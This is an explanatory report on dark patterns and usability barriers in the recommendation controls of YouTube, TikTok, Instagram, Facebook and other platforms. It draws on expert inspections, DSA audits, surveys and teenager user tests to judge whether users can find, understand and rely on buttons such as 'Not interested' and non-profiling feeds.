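# Dark patterns and usability barriers in social media recommendation controls

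## What recommendation controls are and what makes a design a dark pattern

Social media platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook use recommender systems, software that chooses and orders much of what each user sees. They also offer recommendation controls, which are buttons, settings and alternative feeds that let users change what the software recommends. Critics say that many of these controls are hard to find, vague about what they do or weak in their effect. Some call the designs dark patterns, meaning interfaces that deceive people or impair their choices, usually to the provider's benefit.

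Judging whether a recommendation control is a dark pattern requires some idea of what the control must do to work and what the term "dark pattern" covers. Researchers disagree about the term, mainly over whether a design has to be deliberate to count as one.

### How a recommender learns from its users

A recommender uses explicit and implicit signals to estimate how a user will respond to each candidate item, and it puts the most promising items at the top. Explicit signals are feedback that a user gives on purpose, such as a rating or a press of "Not interested". Implicit signals are behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as how long someone watches a video or whether they click on it, save it or forward it. According to *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for authoring one's own feed, most deployed systems learn mainly from behaviour, which is useful for prediction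 but does not necessarily match what a person deliberately wants.

Recommendation systems rely on behaviour partly because it provides more data. Every video yields an implicit signal, even from a user who only watches, while an explicit signal takes effort. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They cite earlier research showing that only a small percentage of users give explicit feedback, and note that researchers typically treat implicit signals as positive. This is a problem for anyone trying to correct a feed, because a person who watches a distressing clip to the end leaves much the same trace as a person who enjoyed it.

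A user's viewing history can outweigh their presses of a "Not interested" button. Suppose a recommender adds one point to a topic's score for each clip that a user watches to the end, and subtracts ten points for each press. A user who has watched thirty war clips and pressed the button twice still has a score of plus ten for war footage, so the recommender keeps showing it, even though one press counts ten times as much as one viewing. Real recommenders are far more complicated, but they also register many more viewings than presses. A press is also ambiguous, because the system has to infer whether the user objects to the clip, the channel, the war or violence in general.

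Designers have no established method for giving users' stated preferences more weight. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), an account of building a news recommender, reports that finding the right blend of explicit preferences and behaviour is far from straightforward. It adds that few of the usual offline accuracy measures consider how closely recommendations follow explicit preferences. A team that tunes its system to those measures could therefore raise its scores even if the controls have very little effect on what users see.

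In tests on TikTok, however, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) found that explicit and implicit signs of disinterest both reduced a topic's presence in the feed, and that explicit ones were more effective in most runs. Users also give implicit signals on purpose, for example by skipping a video quickly so that the system will register dislike. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback".

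### The kinds of control

Platforms offer six main kinds of control:

- Feedback on an item. The "Not interested" option on a TikTok video is the standard example.
- Blocking a channel. YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" is meant to keep one creator's videos out of a user's recommendations.
- Editing history. A YouTube user can delete a video from their watch history, so that the recommender should stop drawing on it.
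- Filtering by keyword or topic. Instagram's Your Algorithm, which runs on a system that Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe for its owner Meta, displays the interests the system has inferred and lets the user add or suppress entries.
- Resetting the feed. TikTok users can refresh their "For You" feed, which then starts again much as it would for a new account.
- Switching to a non-profiling feed, one that does without automated inferences about the user's interests. Instagram's Following feed, with posts from followed accounts in order of date, is an example.

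Item feedback and channel blocking are usually reactive controls because people can use them only after something unwanted has appeared. Someone who wants to avoid graphic footage must therefore see some of it before they can reject it. Keyword filters and topic lists are proactive, since users can state a preference in advance. A reset is less selective than any of these controls because it discards the inferences a user liked along with the ones they did not. A non-profiling feed bypasses the profile without correcting it, so the user loses recommendations they may have valued.

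### What a successful correction requires

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) use "control" to mean that users can select the content they see and the type and degree of personalisation, and can understand the processes behind it. A button alone gives users much less than this. A user can correct their recommendations only if they know the control exists, can reach it and understand it, and if the system then acts on the correction and the effect lasts.

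A user who watched a few clips in the first days of a war may later find her feed full of bombed streets and want them gone. On Xiaohongshu, "Not interested" appears when a user presses and holds a post. If her app works the same way and she has never done this, she does not know that she can object, and scrolling past the posts seems like her only option.

If a friend tells our user about keyword filters, she still has to reach them. The clicks, screens, scrolling and interpretation that a task requires are its interaction cost. In *Available but Not Usable*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this cost for privacy and safety settings on four platforms, first by expert inspection and then with 11 teenagers. They warn that the presence of a setting is little evidence that people can find it, understand it or tell that it has worked. The length of the route is only part of the difficulty,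 because many clicks can cause little trouble if each step is clear. Even on a short route, our user may keep choosing the wrong menu, for example by searching the privacy settings for a filter that the platform keeps under content preferences.

A user can complete every step of a recommendation control and still ask for something other than what she wanted. If she types "war" into a keyword filter, she may not know whether it checks captions, hashtags or the words spoken in the video. A clip about a war may get through if its caption names only a city. If she presses "Not interested" instead, she has to guess whether she has rejected one clip or the whole subject.

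Even if she uses the control correctly, the recommender still has to change what it delivers, and she can't easily tell whether it has. Stray and colleagues point out that feeling in control is different from being in control, since placebo controls may raise satisfaction without improving anything and people may not notice even large effects of controls that work. Her impression after a few days is weak evidence either way, because news coverage of the war may have declined in the meantime. A sound test requires comparing her feed with a similar one in which nobody used the control.

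Finally, the effect has to last. Her choice can be undone if, a week later, she lingers over a report on a ceasefire and the system infers a new interest in the war. It can also be undone if she switches to a feed ordered by date and the app returns her to the personalised one when she next opens it. Guo and colleagues observe that reactions to single items do not show users whether a correction persisted. Their system stores explicit edits separately from inferred interests and gives the edits precedence, so later inference cannot silently undo them.

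Losses at each stage compound. If 80% of the users who reached each of the five stages got through it, about a third of all users would end up with a lasting correction (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Whether users know about, reach and understand a control depends on the interface, while the response and its persistence depend on the software behind it. Either part can fail while the other works. For example, a recommender may respond well to controls in menus that nobody opens. We can't tell from such a failure what the designers intended.

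### From Brignull's coinage to five categories

Harry Brignull, a British user-experience specialist with a doctorate in cognitive science, coined the term dark patterns in 2010 and founded a website to collect examples, as Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull* records. His post introducing the idea, *Dark Patterns* (Brignull, 2010), described them as designs that people had carefully crafted, with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick users into doing things they would not otherwise have done. This intent distinguished them from what he called antipatterns, ordinary bad designs that resulted from laziness or mistakes.

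Brignull's early list of twelve types leaned towards shopping and subscriptions. One was the "roach motel", a situation that is easy to get into and hard to get out of. Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018), in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, looked for the strategies behind such cases. They gathered 118 examples, most of them from social media, practitioners' blogs and news outlets, and sorted them into nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, later merged 262 entries from the lists of academics, practitioners and regulators into 65 patterns on three levels. The top level has five categories. It keeps four of the 2018 categories, adds social engineering, and moves nagging under forced action.

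| Category | What the design does | Hypothetical case in a feed control |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, which dissuades people from it | The switch to a non-profiling feed lies five screens deep |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others through the layout, wording or defaults | Personalisation is on by default, and the "off" option appears in pale grey |
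| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would change a user's decision | A topic filter expires after 30 days, and only a help page mentions it |
| Forced action | Demands an additional or tangential step before the user can go on | Users must share their contacts before they can edit their interests |
| Social engineering | Exploits cognitive biases or the wish to follow social norms | A prompt tells users that most people prefer the personalised feed |

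Two of the narrower patterns fit recommendation controls closely. A "privacy maze" makes people go through many pages without an overview of the options. "Feedforward ambiguity" is a mismatch between what an interface leads people to expect from a choice and what the choice does. A "Not interested" button with no explanation of its scope is a likely example of feedforward ambiguity.

### Why such designs are objectionable

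A list of dark pattern categories does not explain what is wrong with the designs in it. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, compared 19 definitions from research, law and regulation and found no element common to all of them. Several define dark patterns as deceptive, but many of the designs that researchers list, such as a setting placed at the bottom of a long menu, contain no false information.

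Mathur and colleagues concluded that dark patterns share only a broad resemblance, in that they alter either the choices open to a user or the information the user receives. A design can alter choices by burdening some options more than others, removing options, treating groups of users differently or concealing how it influences people. It can alter information by creating false beliefs or by hiding and delaying facts. Unequal burden is the attribute most relevant to feeds. Mathur and colleagues illustrate it with a cookie notice on the news site HuffPost, where users could press "OK" immediately but had to go through seven screens to refuse.

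Mathur and colleagues give four reasons to object to dark patterns. A design may reduce a person's welfare through lost money or privacy, or wasted effort. It may harm people collectively, for instance by weakening competition. It may defeat the aims of a law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which prohibits manipulative interfaces. Or it may undermine autonomy, the right to act on one's own reasons.

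Each ground has difficulties. To show that the user with the war footage is worse off, a critic has to compare her feed with what it would have been under a fair design, but preferences are unstable and hard to measure. The legal ground is easier to measure, but a critic who uses it has to accept the law's aims. Autonomy seems the most natural ground for objecting to a poor feed control, since the user has a reason to avoid the footage and the interface stops her from acting on it. It is also the broadest, because it applies even to a default filter for graphic violence, which interferes with people's choices but which many would welcome.

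### Intent, effect and plain bad design

A usability barrier is anything in an interface that makes a task harder to find, understand or finish, whether or not the designer intended it. Much of what researchers call obstruction fits this definition, but not every usability barrier is a dark pattern. A vague label, for example, may result from carelessness. Conversely, some dark patterns cause no difficulty in use. Gray, Kou and colleagues remark that nagging and forced action can do well in usability tests, at the expense of the user's choice.

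Whether a barrier also counts as a dark pattern depends on the definition. Mathur and colleagues count eight of the 19 definitions as involving the designer's intent. This count is generous, because it includes a California privacy law that covers interfaces with the "substantial effect" of impairing choice and a proposed US law that covers "purpose or substantial effect". More recent academic definitions tend to leave out intent. The definition in *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), for example, includes any design that covertly or overtly makes people do what they would not otherwise do.

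The change is clearest in the definition of obstruction. In 2018 Gray and colleagues defined it as making an interaction harder than it inherently needs to be "with the intent to dissuade an action". The 2024 definition by Gray and colleagues keeps nearly all of this but requires only that the design dissuade the user, not that it was intended to.

One of the 2018 examples can test both versions. In iOS 6, an old version of the iPhone's operating system, Apple switched ad tracking on by default, put the control in an obscure part of the settings menu and gave it confusing wording. All three choices favoured tracking, which is some evidence that Apple made them on purpose. But settings menus can also become disorganised by accident, and Apple later moved the option to a more sensible place and reworded it plainly. It could have done so because it had noticed a mistake or because it had given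 way to criticism. Without internal documents, testimony or records of design tests, the case remains unproven under the 2018 definition.

Under the 2024 definition, the later redesign counts against the earlier design because it showed that the task could have been easier. The definition still requires showing that the old menu put people off, by finding users who wanted to stop the tracking but did not manage to. An effect test therefore needs evidence too, but outsiders can collect it.

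Its weakness is that it can include designs that are merely clumsy as well as deliberate ones. Comparing the effort needed to turn a setting on and off helps to distinguish them. If turning personalisation on takes one tap and turning it off takes nine, the design favours one outcome, whatever the designer intended. If every setting in the menu is equally hard to find, poor organisation is the more likely explanation. Many cases are less clear. One teenager in Dong and colleagues' study looked for "screen time" on YouTube and needed help because the platform's label was "Remind me to take a break". The label is clearly a usability barrier, but the teenager's difficulty doesn't show why YouTube chose it.

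## Expert inspections of recommendation controls on YouTube and other platforms

In an expert inspection, people with experience of interface design try to use a recommendation control themselves, rather than watching ordinary users try. They follow every route to the control and judge each screen against established principles. Researchers have inspected controls on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and several other platforms, and have mostly found them hard to reach or unclear in their effects.

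### How an inspection works

Inspectors often start with a new account so that they see the default settings. From the home screen, they follow each button, menu and link that might lead to the control and take a screenshot at every step. They use the resulting map to count the steps on each route and to see which routes end without reaching a control or loop back to an earlier page. Dong and colleagues mapped teenagers' safety settings this way before testing the settings with teenagers.

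The inspectors then judge what they have mapped. A common procedure is heuristic evaluation, which compares an interface with a list of general principles, or heuristics. *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (2025), a comparison of human and AI evaluators, lists ten that the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen proposed. Five of them bear closely on recommendation controls:

- Visibility of system status. After a user presses "Not interested", the interface should show what has happened.
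- Match between the system and the real world. Labels should use words that people know.
- User control and freedom. People should be able to undo a choice.
- Consistency. A name should refer to the same thing on every page.
- Recognition rather than recall. People should be able to see their options without having to remember a hidden gesture.

Each expert normally works alone. The group then merges its lists and rates every problem from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (catastrophic).

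A single inspector misses many of an interface's usability problems. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (2025), which tests whether AI can do these inspections, cites an early study in which individual evaluators found 20% to 50% of the problems and five evaluators together found 55% to 90%. If evaluators missed problems independently, five who each found 20% would together find 67% (1 − 0.8^5), and five who each found 50% would find 97%. The real figures are lower, presumably because experts tend to notice the same obvious faults. Inspection is faster and cheaper than testing with users, but experts also disagree about how severe a problem is, as *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) notes. An inspection is therefore better at showing that a fault exists than at ruling out others.

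### Superbloom's audit of YouTube

In 2020 the design organisation Simply Secure (now Superbloom) mapped YouTube's recommendation controls. It published the results in 2021 with Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla had been collecting volunteers' reports of unwanted YouTube videos and had learned that people did not feel in control of their recommendations or know how to change them. It wanted to know how much of this was due to the interface.

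Superbloom created a new YouTube account, traced the paths a user could take to customise recommendations, and asked whether the design supported control, freedom and transparency. Its audit credits three contributors but does not report whether they inspected the site separately, and it gives no severity ratings. The audit's strength is its screenshots, which let readers check most of the findings about layout and wording.

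The most obvious fault was on the Settings page, where YouTube told users that they could choose what they saw on the platform. Superbloom checked every section of the settings and found no control that did this. Users who want to correct their feed might well look in the settings first, and if they find nothing, they could reasonably conclude that no such control exists.

This finding is now partly out of date. YouTube currently tells app users to delete searches through Settings, under "Manage all history", and states that deleted searches stop influencing recommendations. Mozilla also acknowledged in 2022 that YouTube had added a central hub for managing account settings and privacy.

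Superbloom judged the controls on YouTube's Home page more favorably. They sat beside the video, section or channel they affected, so users could easily find them and tell what they applied to. (By contrast, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* describes TikTok's "Not interested" option as "unintuitively buried in the interface".) However, YouTube's Home page controls were only reactive, so users could not specify in advance what they wanted to see.

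YouTube has since added some proactive control through topic buttons near the top of the Home page, which let viewers narrow the page to one subject. But the topics are based on YouTube's existing personalised suggestions, as *Manage your recommendations and search results* explains, so the buttons help viewers pursue an inferred interest rather than reject one. The "Not" option that appears with a chosen topic only lets viewers report that a video doesn't belong under that topic.

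Custom feeds go further by letting viewers describe what they want in their own words. Sharma (2026), in *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*, reported in October that users could save three such feeds, or eight with a Premium subscription. According to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members*, they are available only to signed-in viewers in the United States who use YouTube in English. YouTube deletes a prompt after 30 days without use. A custom feed appears alongside the main one, so a viewer who asks for gardening videos may still see footage of bombed streets on Home.

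### The route through "Not interested"

Suppose the user who watched clips in the first days of a war now finds another on her Home page and wants to stop seeing videos about the war. The steps below combine the current instructions in YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* with the messages Superbloom recorded in 2020.

1. She opens the "More" menu, a three-dot button beside the video's title. She can see from its position which video it concerns, but nothing about three dots suggests that she can object to the video there.
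2. She clicks "Not interested". YouTube removes the video and offers "Undo" and "Tell us why". She now knows that her click registered and that she can reverse it. She doesn't know whether she has rejected the clip, the channel or the war.
3. She clicks "Tell us why" and can answer either that she has already watched the video or that she doesn't like it. Neither answer lets her name the war.
4. She submits her answer, and YouTube replies that it will "tune" her recommendations. She learns that YouTube has received the answer, but not what will change, how soon or for how long.

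The two answers at the third step help YouTube distinguish videos a user has already seen from videos the user dislikes. Someone who dismisses a video because she has already seen it may still want similar ones. But Superbloom objected that the choices were too few to teach the system what else a user might not want to see. YouTube still lists the same two reasons, with "Don't recommend channel" as a third on televisions and games consoles, and still describes the result as tuning.

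The confirmation after "Don't recommend channel" was clearer and more informative, which Superbloom took as proof that YouTube could explain itself when it wanted to. A less suspicious explanation is that a channel is a definite set of videos, so the effect of blocking it is easy to describe. When a user rejects a single video, the recommender has to estimate which other videos are similar, and no short message can list them.

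YouTube could still tell users which effects of its controls are uncertain. Mozilla suggested explaining that "Don't recommend channel" will reliably reduce videos from that channel but that similar channels may still appear. It also wanted labels to name a button's effect, as in "Block future recommendations on this topic", rather than the signal it sends, as in "I don't like this recommendation". These labels would remove much of the user's confusion, but only if the buttons had the stated effects. Inspectors can judge whether a message is clear, but checking whether it is true requires tracking what YouTube recommends afterwards.

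Withdrawing the feedback later is harder than giving it. Mozilla counted at least two clicks to reject a recommendation, and both happen beside the video. Once the "Undo" option has gone, users who change their minds have to go to My Activity, a separate Google page, find "Other Google activity", select the entry for "Not interested" feedback and delete all the feedback they have submitted. This is a usability barrier, but it doesn't fit the idea that YouTube makes rejection difficult in order to keep people watching, because it makes rejected videos harder to restore.

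### The route through the history settings

Our user might instead try to remove the war clips from her watch history. Superbloom found this part of the site much more confusing than the Home page. Each pop-up contained several links, and a user had to go through multiple pages to find any guidance. Two different pages were named "YouTube History". The Watch History and Search History controls both had links labelled "My Activity", but the links led to different pages. Several differently worded links opened the same auto-delete pop-up. Some routes could lead a user back to a page she had already seen without her having changed a setting.

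According to YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off*, she now starts at My Activity, where she finds that her YouTube history is part of her wider Google account. She may have to sign in again. She must select "YouTube History" and then "Manage history" before she sees the videos she has watched, which she can search. To delete a war clip, she clicks the cross beside it. If she uses the "Delete" button to clear the whole first week of the war, she also loses her searches from that week, as YouTube warns in a note on the help page.

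She also can't easily tell how much the deletion will achieve. YouTube states that it will not base future recommendations on the deleted material, but in its British instructions it says only that removing a video "may reduce the chance" of similar recommendations. The two statements are compatible. If she watched thirty war clips and deletes one, the system can no longer use that clip but still has the other twenty-nine, along with any related searches and likes. A user who reads only the first statement may expect far more from one deletion than she will get.

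Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* describes a much shorter route that is now available, which is to open History from YouTube's left sidebar and choose "Remove from watch history" in a video's three-dot menu. It also describes a longer path through the Google Account page, then "Data & privacy", then "Personalization settings". Including the route through Settings in the app, there are at least four ways to reach the history controls.

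Superbloom accepted that several routes to one page can help people who miss the expected path, but objected to having too many. The names remain a problem, since a user may see "History", "YouTube History", "Manage history" and "Manage all history" without knowing which of them lead to the same place. Help pages describe the routes that work, so they can't show whether the loops from 2020 still exist. Checking that would require mapping the routes again.

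### Whether the obstacles were deliberate

Superbloom went beyond its evidence when it concluded that some of the designs were intentionally deceptive. Its reason was that YouTube's business depends on engagement. That commercial motive makes deliberate obstruction more plausible, but neither the motive nor a map of the history pages can establish that anyone at YouTube designed them to put users off. The pages could also have become tangled because they join two systems, YouTube's own menus and the settings for Google accounts.

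Two of Superbloom's own remarks weaken its conclusion. It inferred from the position of the Home page controls that YouTube meant people to see and use them. It also suggested that people would probably watch more if they could tune their recommendations easily. If so, poor controls reduce viewing time, and YouTube had a financial reason not to make them poor on purpose. YouTube may have believed otherwise, but the audit contains no evidence of its beliefs.

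Superbloom argued that each additional step or loop makes a user less likely to reach the final page. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the audit what share of users give up.

### Feeds without profiling on Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok

More recent inspections have judged platforms against legal duties as well as usability principles. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling, and to make the choice between feeds directly and easily accessible from where they rank the content. In *Exploratory Study of Manipulative Design*, written for the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, Mohanlal (2025) checked whether three social media platforms met these requirements. The check was part of a wider search for 30 manipulative patterns on those platforms and on three shopping and travel sites. She used both personal accounts and accounts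 for invented people, and compared the desktop and mobile versions where possible.

All three social media platforms offered a non-profiling feed. The table combines Mohanlal's full report with *Investigation*, her summary for the DSA Observatory, a research hub on the regulation.

| Platform | Where the user finds the choice | Whether it persists when she reopens the app |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | On a separate "Feeds" page | No, the profiled feed returns |
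| Snapchat | In the app's settings, among the personalisation options | Yes |
| TikTok | Under "Manage feeds", after she presses and holds the screen | Yes |

TikTok's route is short but requires a gesture the user must already know, so it fails the principle of recognition rather than recall. The gesture replaces the "For You" feed with a feed of popular videos, and the change persists. Facebook's separate page may be easier to discover, but the user has to return to it every time she opens the app. If the switch takes two taps and she opens the app five times a day, she will make 3,650 taps a year to keep one preference. Facebook does not save her choice of comment order either. She can sort comments by newest, but Mohanlal found that the order went back to "Most relevant" with every new post.

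Bits of Freedom wanted findings it could use for lobbying and enforcement, so it had an interest in finding faults. Mohanlal judged that the choice of recommender on Facebook was not directly accessible from the default feed, but the accounting firm EY, which inspected Facebook for its owner, Meta, concluded that it was "directly and easily accessible from the online interface". *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared EY's report with the first reports on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, all produced under the DSA, which obliges the largest platforms to pay for independent annual audits.

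The two inspections took place at different times, so a redesign could explain some of the disagreement. EY and Mohanlal also seem to have applied different tests. EY's conclusion refers to the online interface in general, whereas Mohanlal looked for a switch in the feed itself, which is closer to the wording of the law. A separate page a few taps away could pass EY's test and fail hers. Neither inspection measured how many Facebook users find the page.

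The auditors also tried to establish whether the recommenders responded to the controls, which mapping the interface cannot show. For YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options and reported that the choices influenced the system. Solarova and colleagues point out that EY did not measure how much. KPMG, which audited TikTok, said it could not obtain enough evidence to determine whether the recommender had responded properly throughout the audit period. Solarova and colleagues argue that no check at a single moment can establish this for a whole period, because platforms keep retraining their systems and changing their interfaces.

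### Explanations and controls across six platforms

To compare platforms more systematically, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, catalogued what they call transparency cues in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. These are places where an app explains or discloses an automated decision or lets users respond to it, such as a "Why am I seeing this?" link or a "See less" button. They recorded the path to each cue and coded its position, its content and what a user could do with it. Of the 210 instances they collected, 114 concerned recommendations and the rest concerned advertising or the enforcement of platform rules.

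Guo and Wei measure effort by interaction depth, the number of actions a user takes to reach the first explanation or option. Labels beside a post have a depth of zero. The median was two actions for cues in pop-up menus and information panels, four for those in settings and five for those in policy documents. Of the recommendation cues, 9% were visible beside the content they concerned, compared with 36% of the advertising cues. They attribute the difference partly to better-established systems for disclosing advertisements. The difference also suggests that platforms can fit such information on the screen when they have a reason to.

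Guo and Wei would judge YouTube's three-dot menu more harshly than Superbloom did. Superbloom liked the menu's position beside the video, whereas Guo and Wei count anything inside such a menu as displaced because the user has to open it first. Both descriptions are accurate, since users can easily tell which video the menu belongs to but can't see "Not interested" until they open it.

Vague wording was also common beyond YouTube. Only 9% of the cues explained what a choice would affect or how long it would last. Among the cues that let users do something, 86% lacked this explanation. Our user's uncertainty about "Not interested" is therefore typical of these apps. Guo and Wei recommend that platforms state the scope and duration of each choice next to the control.

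Guo and Wei describe their figures as snapshots, since interfaces vary with the region, the device, the account and the tests a platform is running. The percentages give every cue equal weight, so a button millions of people see each day counts the same as a line in a policy document. Interaction depth doesn't count the wrong menus people open along the way, which inspectors can learn about only by watching users try.

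## Surveys and user tests: whether people know, find and understand the controls

Inspectors who map the route to a control already know that it exists and what the platform calls it. Other users may not, so researchers have surveyed them about what they know and have tried, and have watched small groups look for settings on their own phones. The surveys suggest that many YouTube users have never heard of some of its most useful buttons. In the user tests, people who looked for a setting usually reached it, though often by an indirect route.

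### How many people know the buttons

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, asked US adults about four ways to correct YouTube's recommendations. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept the 274 who passed three attention checks. Because this group was younger than YouTube's adult audience, they weighted the answers by age and gender. They showed participants a screenshot of each button and asked if they had known about it before the survey. 44% had not known about the "Not interested" button, with a margin of error of about seven points.

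People who knew about a button and had seen unwanted recommendations then said whether they had used the button to remove them. Those who had used it rated it from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (completely effective).

| YouTube control | Knew it existed | Had used it, among those who knew it and had met unwanted recommendations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 93.9% | 37.8% | 2.52 |
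| Not interested | 56.0% | 82.8% | 3.42 |
| Delete from watch history | 51.4% | 53.6% | 3.76 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35.4% | 80.5% | 4.10 |

The 82.8% for "Not interested" leaves out everyone who had never heard of the button. Multiplying it by the share who knew the button suggests that about 46% of all respondents had used it (0.560 × 0.828 ≈ 0.46). This is an upper limit, because some people who knew the button had never seen an unwanted recommendation and so had no reason to press it. In the unweighted counts, 122 (47%) of the 258 people who gave a definite answer about knowing the button went on to rate it from experience.

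Out of every 100 users, about 44 didn't know about the button, and at most 46 had used it. Most of those who hadn't used it didn't do so because they didn't know it existed. Liu and colleagues found it especially troubling that some people who had seen unwanted recommendations, and so had a reason to look for a remedy, still didn't know about the button.

A button's placement explains only part of the difference in awareness. Nearly everyone knew "Dislike", which is visible on every video's page. But far more people knew "Not interested" than "Don't recommend channel", even though both are in the same three-dot menu. Perhaps some had seen the words "Not interested" on another platform.

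The ratings also don't match how well the buttons work. People rated "Not interested" below both "Delete" and "Don't recommend channel", although it removed more unwanted videos than either in the automated-account tests that accompanied the survey. Users can easily check whether a blocked channel has gone, but it is much harder to notice that a subject has become less common.

Actual awareness may well be lower than the survey suggests. Recognising a button in a screenshot is easier than thinking of it while browsing. People who take online surveys for money are also probably more familiar with websites than the average YouTube user, and weighting by age and gender doesn't correct for that.

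In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 US users, without showing them screenshots, to name three things in the YouTube app that made them feel most in control of how they spent their time there, and three that made them feel least in control. Three people praised "Not interested", and one mentioned deleting videos from the watch history. Lukoff and colleagues concluded that most participants either didn't know about the recommendation settings or found them inadequate. The evidence for this is weak, because people can know about a button without connecting it to how they spend their time.

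### Watching teenagers look for settings

Dong and colleagues tested teenagers on six tasks across TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube: setting a screen-time limit, making an account private, managing notifications, reporting content, downloading account data and deleting an account. None of these tasks adjusts recommendations, so the results are only indirect evidence about feed controls. They are useful because feed controls often sit in the same menus and use the same gestures.

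In November 2025, two of the researchers first took the most direct route to each setting and counted the clicks, to set an expert baseline, the minimum for someone who knows exactly where to go. *Clicks, Screens, and Control* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the team's earlier paper, included only an expert evaluation of this kind. In the same month, the 11 teenagers, aged 14 to 17, tried the tasks, each on two platforms they already used. They shared their phone screens and said what they were looking for as they went. The researchers helped only when a teenager asked for a hint, got stuck or ran into a technical problem.

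For each attempt, the researchers counted the clicks, scrolls, screens and pop-ups. They also rated the teenager's difficulty on a four-level scale. One teenager made only 13 clicks while reporting a YouTube video but took almost 11 minutes after starting in the wrong part of the app.

The teenagers completed 73 of the 88 attempts (83%) on their own and 13 with help. They failed to complete the other two, one of them because Instagram's menu had no option to report the content. The 83% somewhat overstates their success, since it includes 17 attempts at managing notifications, which they could complete by opening the settings and changing nothing. Without those attempts, the figure is 79%. The success rate also varied greatly by task. All 12 attempts to make an account private succeeded without help, but four of the six teenagers who tried to delete an Instagram account needed help.

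Most tasks took the teenagers more clicks than the experts, as these examples show.

| Task | Expert clicks | Teenagers' average | Range | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a screen-time limit on YouTube | 4 | 13.0 | 6–21 | 4 |
| Report content on YouTube | 4 | 9.5 | 4–15 | 4 |
| Report content on Snapchat | 5 | 11.3 | 5–24 | 3 |
| Delete a TikTok account | 5 | 10.6 | 9–12 | 7 |
| Delete an Instagram account | 13 | 19.7 | 14–34 | 6 |
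| Manage notifications on Instagram | 83 | 4.6 | 2–7 | 5 |

With so few attempts, the ranges are more informative than the averages. Every teenager who deleted a TikTok account needed between 9 and 12 clicks, so the extra effort came from the route they all had to follow. On Snapchat, two teenagers reported content in five clicks, matching the experts' count, while the third searched the friends list and took 24. The experts' count did not account for users looking in the wrong place.

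The experts needed 83 clicks to turn off every kind of Instagram notification. The teenagers averaged fewer than five because they stopped early. One left the existing settings alone, and another used a temporary pause. A low click count can therefore mislead unless researchers also check what settings the user ended up with. The comparison is also inexact for all the tasks, because the experts began at the home screen and the teenagers began wherever their last task had ended.

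Reporting is the task most like rejecting a recommendation. The option is in a three-dot menu on YouTube and Instagram, and appears after a long press on TikTok and Snapchat. In six of the 20 attempts, the teenager needed help or didn't finish. One looked for the option on TikTok without realising that they had to hold a finger on the video. After sending a report, some couldn't tell whether it had worked. Two teenagers were surprised to find the content still on their Snapchat screens.

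Experience on one platform sometimes helped teenagers on the next and sometimes misled them. One who had just set a time limit on Instagram expected TikTok to work the same way and found the setting at once. Another tried to delete an Instagram account by following the steps that had worked on TikTok and got lost. People who move between apps may have similar trouble with feed controls, whose names and locations also differ.

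The tests also supported some of the experts' judgements, but not all. The experts had classed some of Instagram's questions about why a user was deleting their account as trick questions, but the teenagers' attempts gave no consistent evidence that the wording misled them. The experts had also criticised Instagram for giving prominence to deactivating an account, which is less permanent than deleting it, and two teenagers, for example, hesitated at that point.

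All of these figures probably understate the trouble people have in ordinary use, because the researchers told the teenagers that each setting existed when they set the tasks. In the survey, 44% of YouTube users did not know that "Not interested" existed. One teenager said of the option to download account data, "I didn't even know this was a thing."

### What people think the controls do

Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'* concerns people who had already tried to change their recommendations. The 2,757 YouTube users who answered its optional survey between December 2021 and April 2022 described an attempt in their own words. Researchers then sorted the answers by theme and interviewed five respondents.

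Of the people who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that doing so had not changed their recommendations at all, 27.6% had noticed a change, and 23.0% reported mixed results. These percentages exclude 596 responses that did not mention the controls, so the 39.3% represents about 850 people, or 31% of everyone who responded. About half of those who had used the controls reported at least some change, so Mozilla's overview of the research, *Does This Button Work?*, overstates the result when it says that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations at all.

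The sample was also far from typical. Respondents had all installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for studying unwanted YouTube recommendations, and Mozilla assumed that many of them wanted to express their feelings about the platform. Mozilla warned against generalizing to all YouTube users, and it had collected no demographic data with which to weight the answers, as Liu and colleagues did. The respondents were probably more dissatisfied and better informed than other users. Among those who had taken some step to control their recommendations, 78.3% mentioned YouTube's own tools or settings. The survey therefore can't show how many YouTube users know about the controls, but it does record what happened to people who tried hard to change their recommendations.

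Among respondents who reported mixed results, 23.7% said that unwanted videos went away but later came back. Another 12.3% said that "Don't recommend channel" blocked the channel but similar videos kept appearing from other channels, and 9.3% said that their recommendations changed only slowly and with sustained effort.

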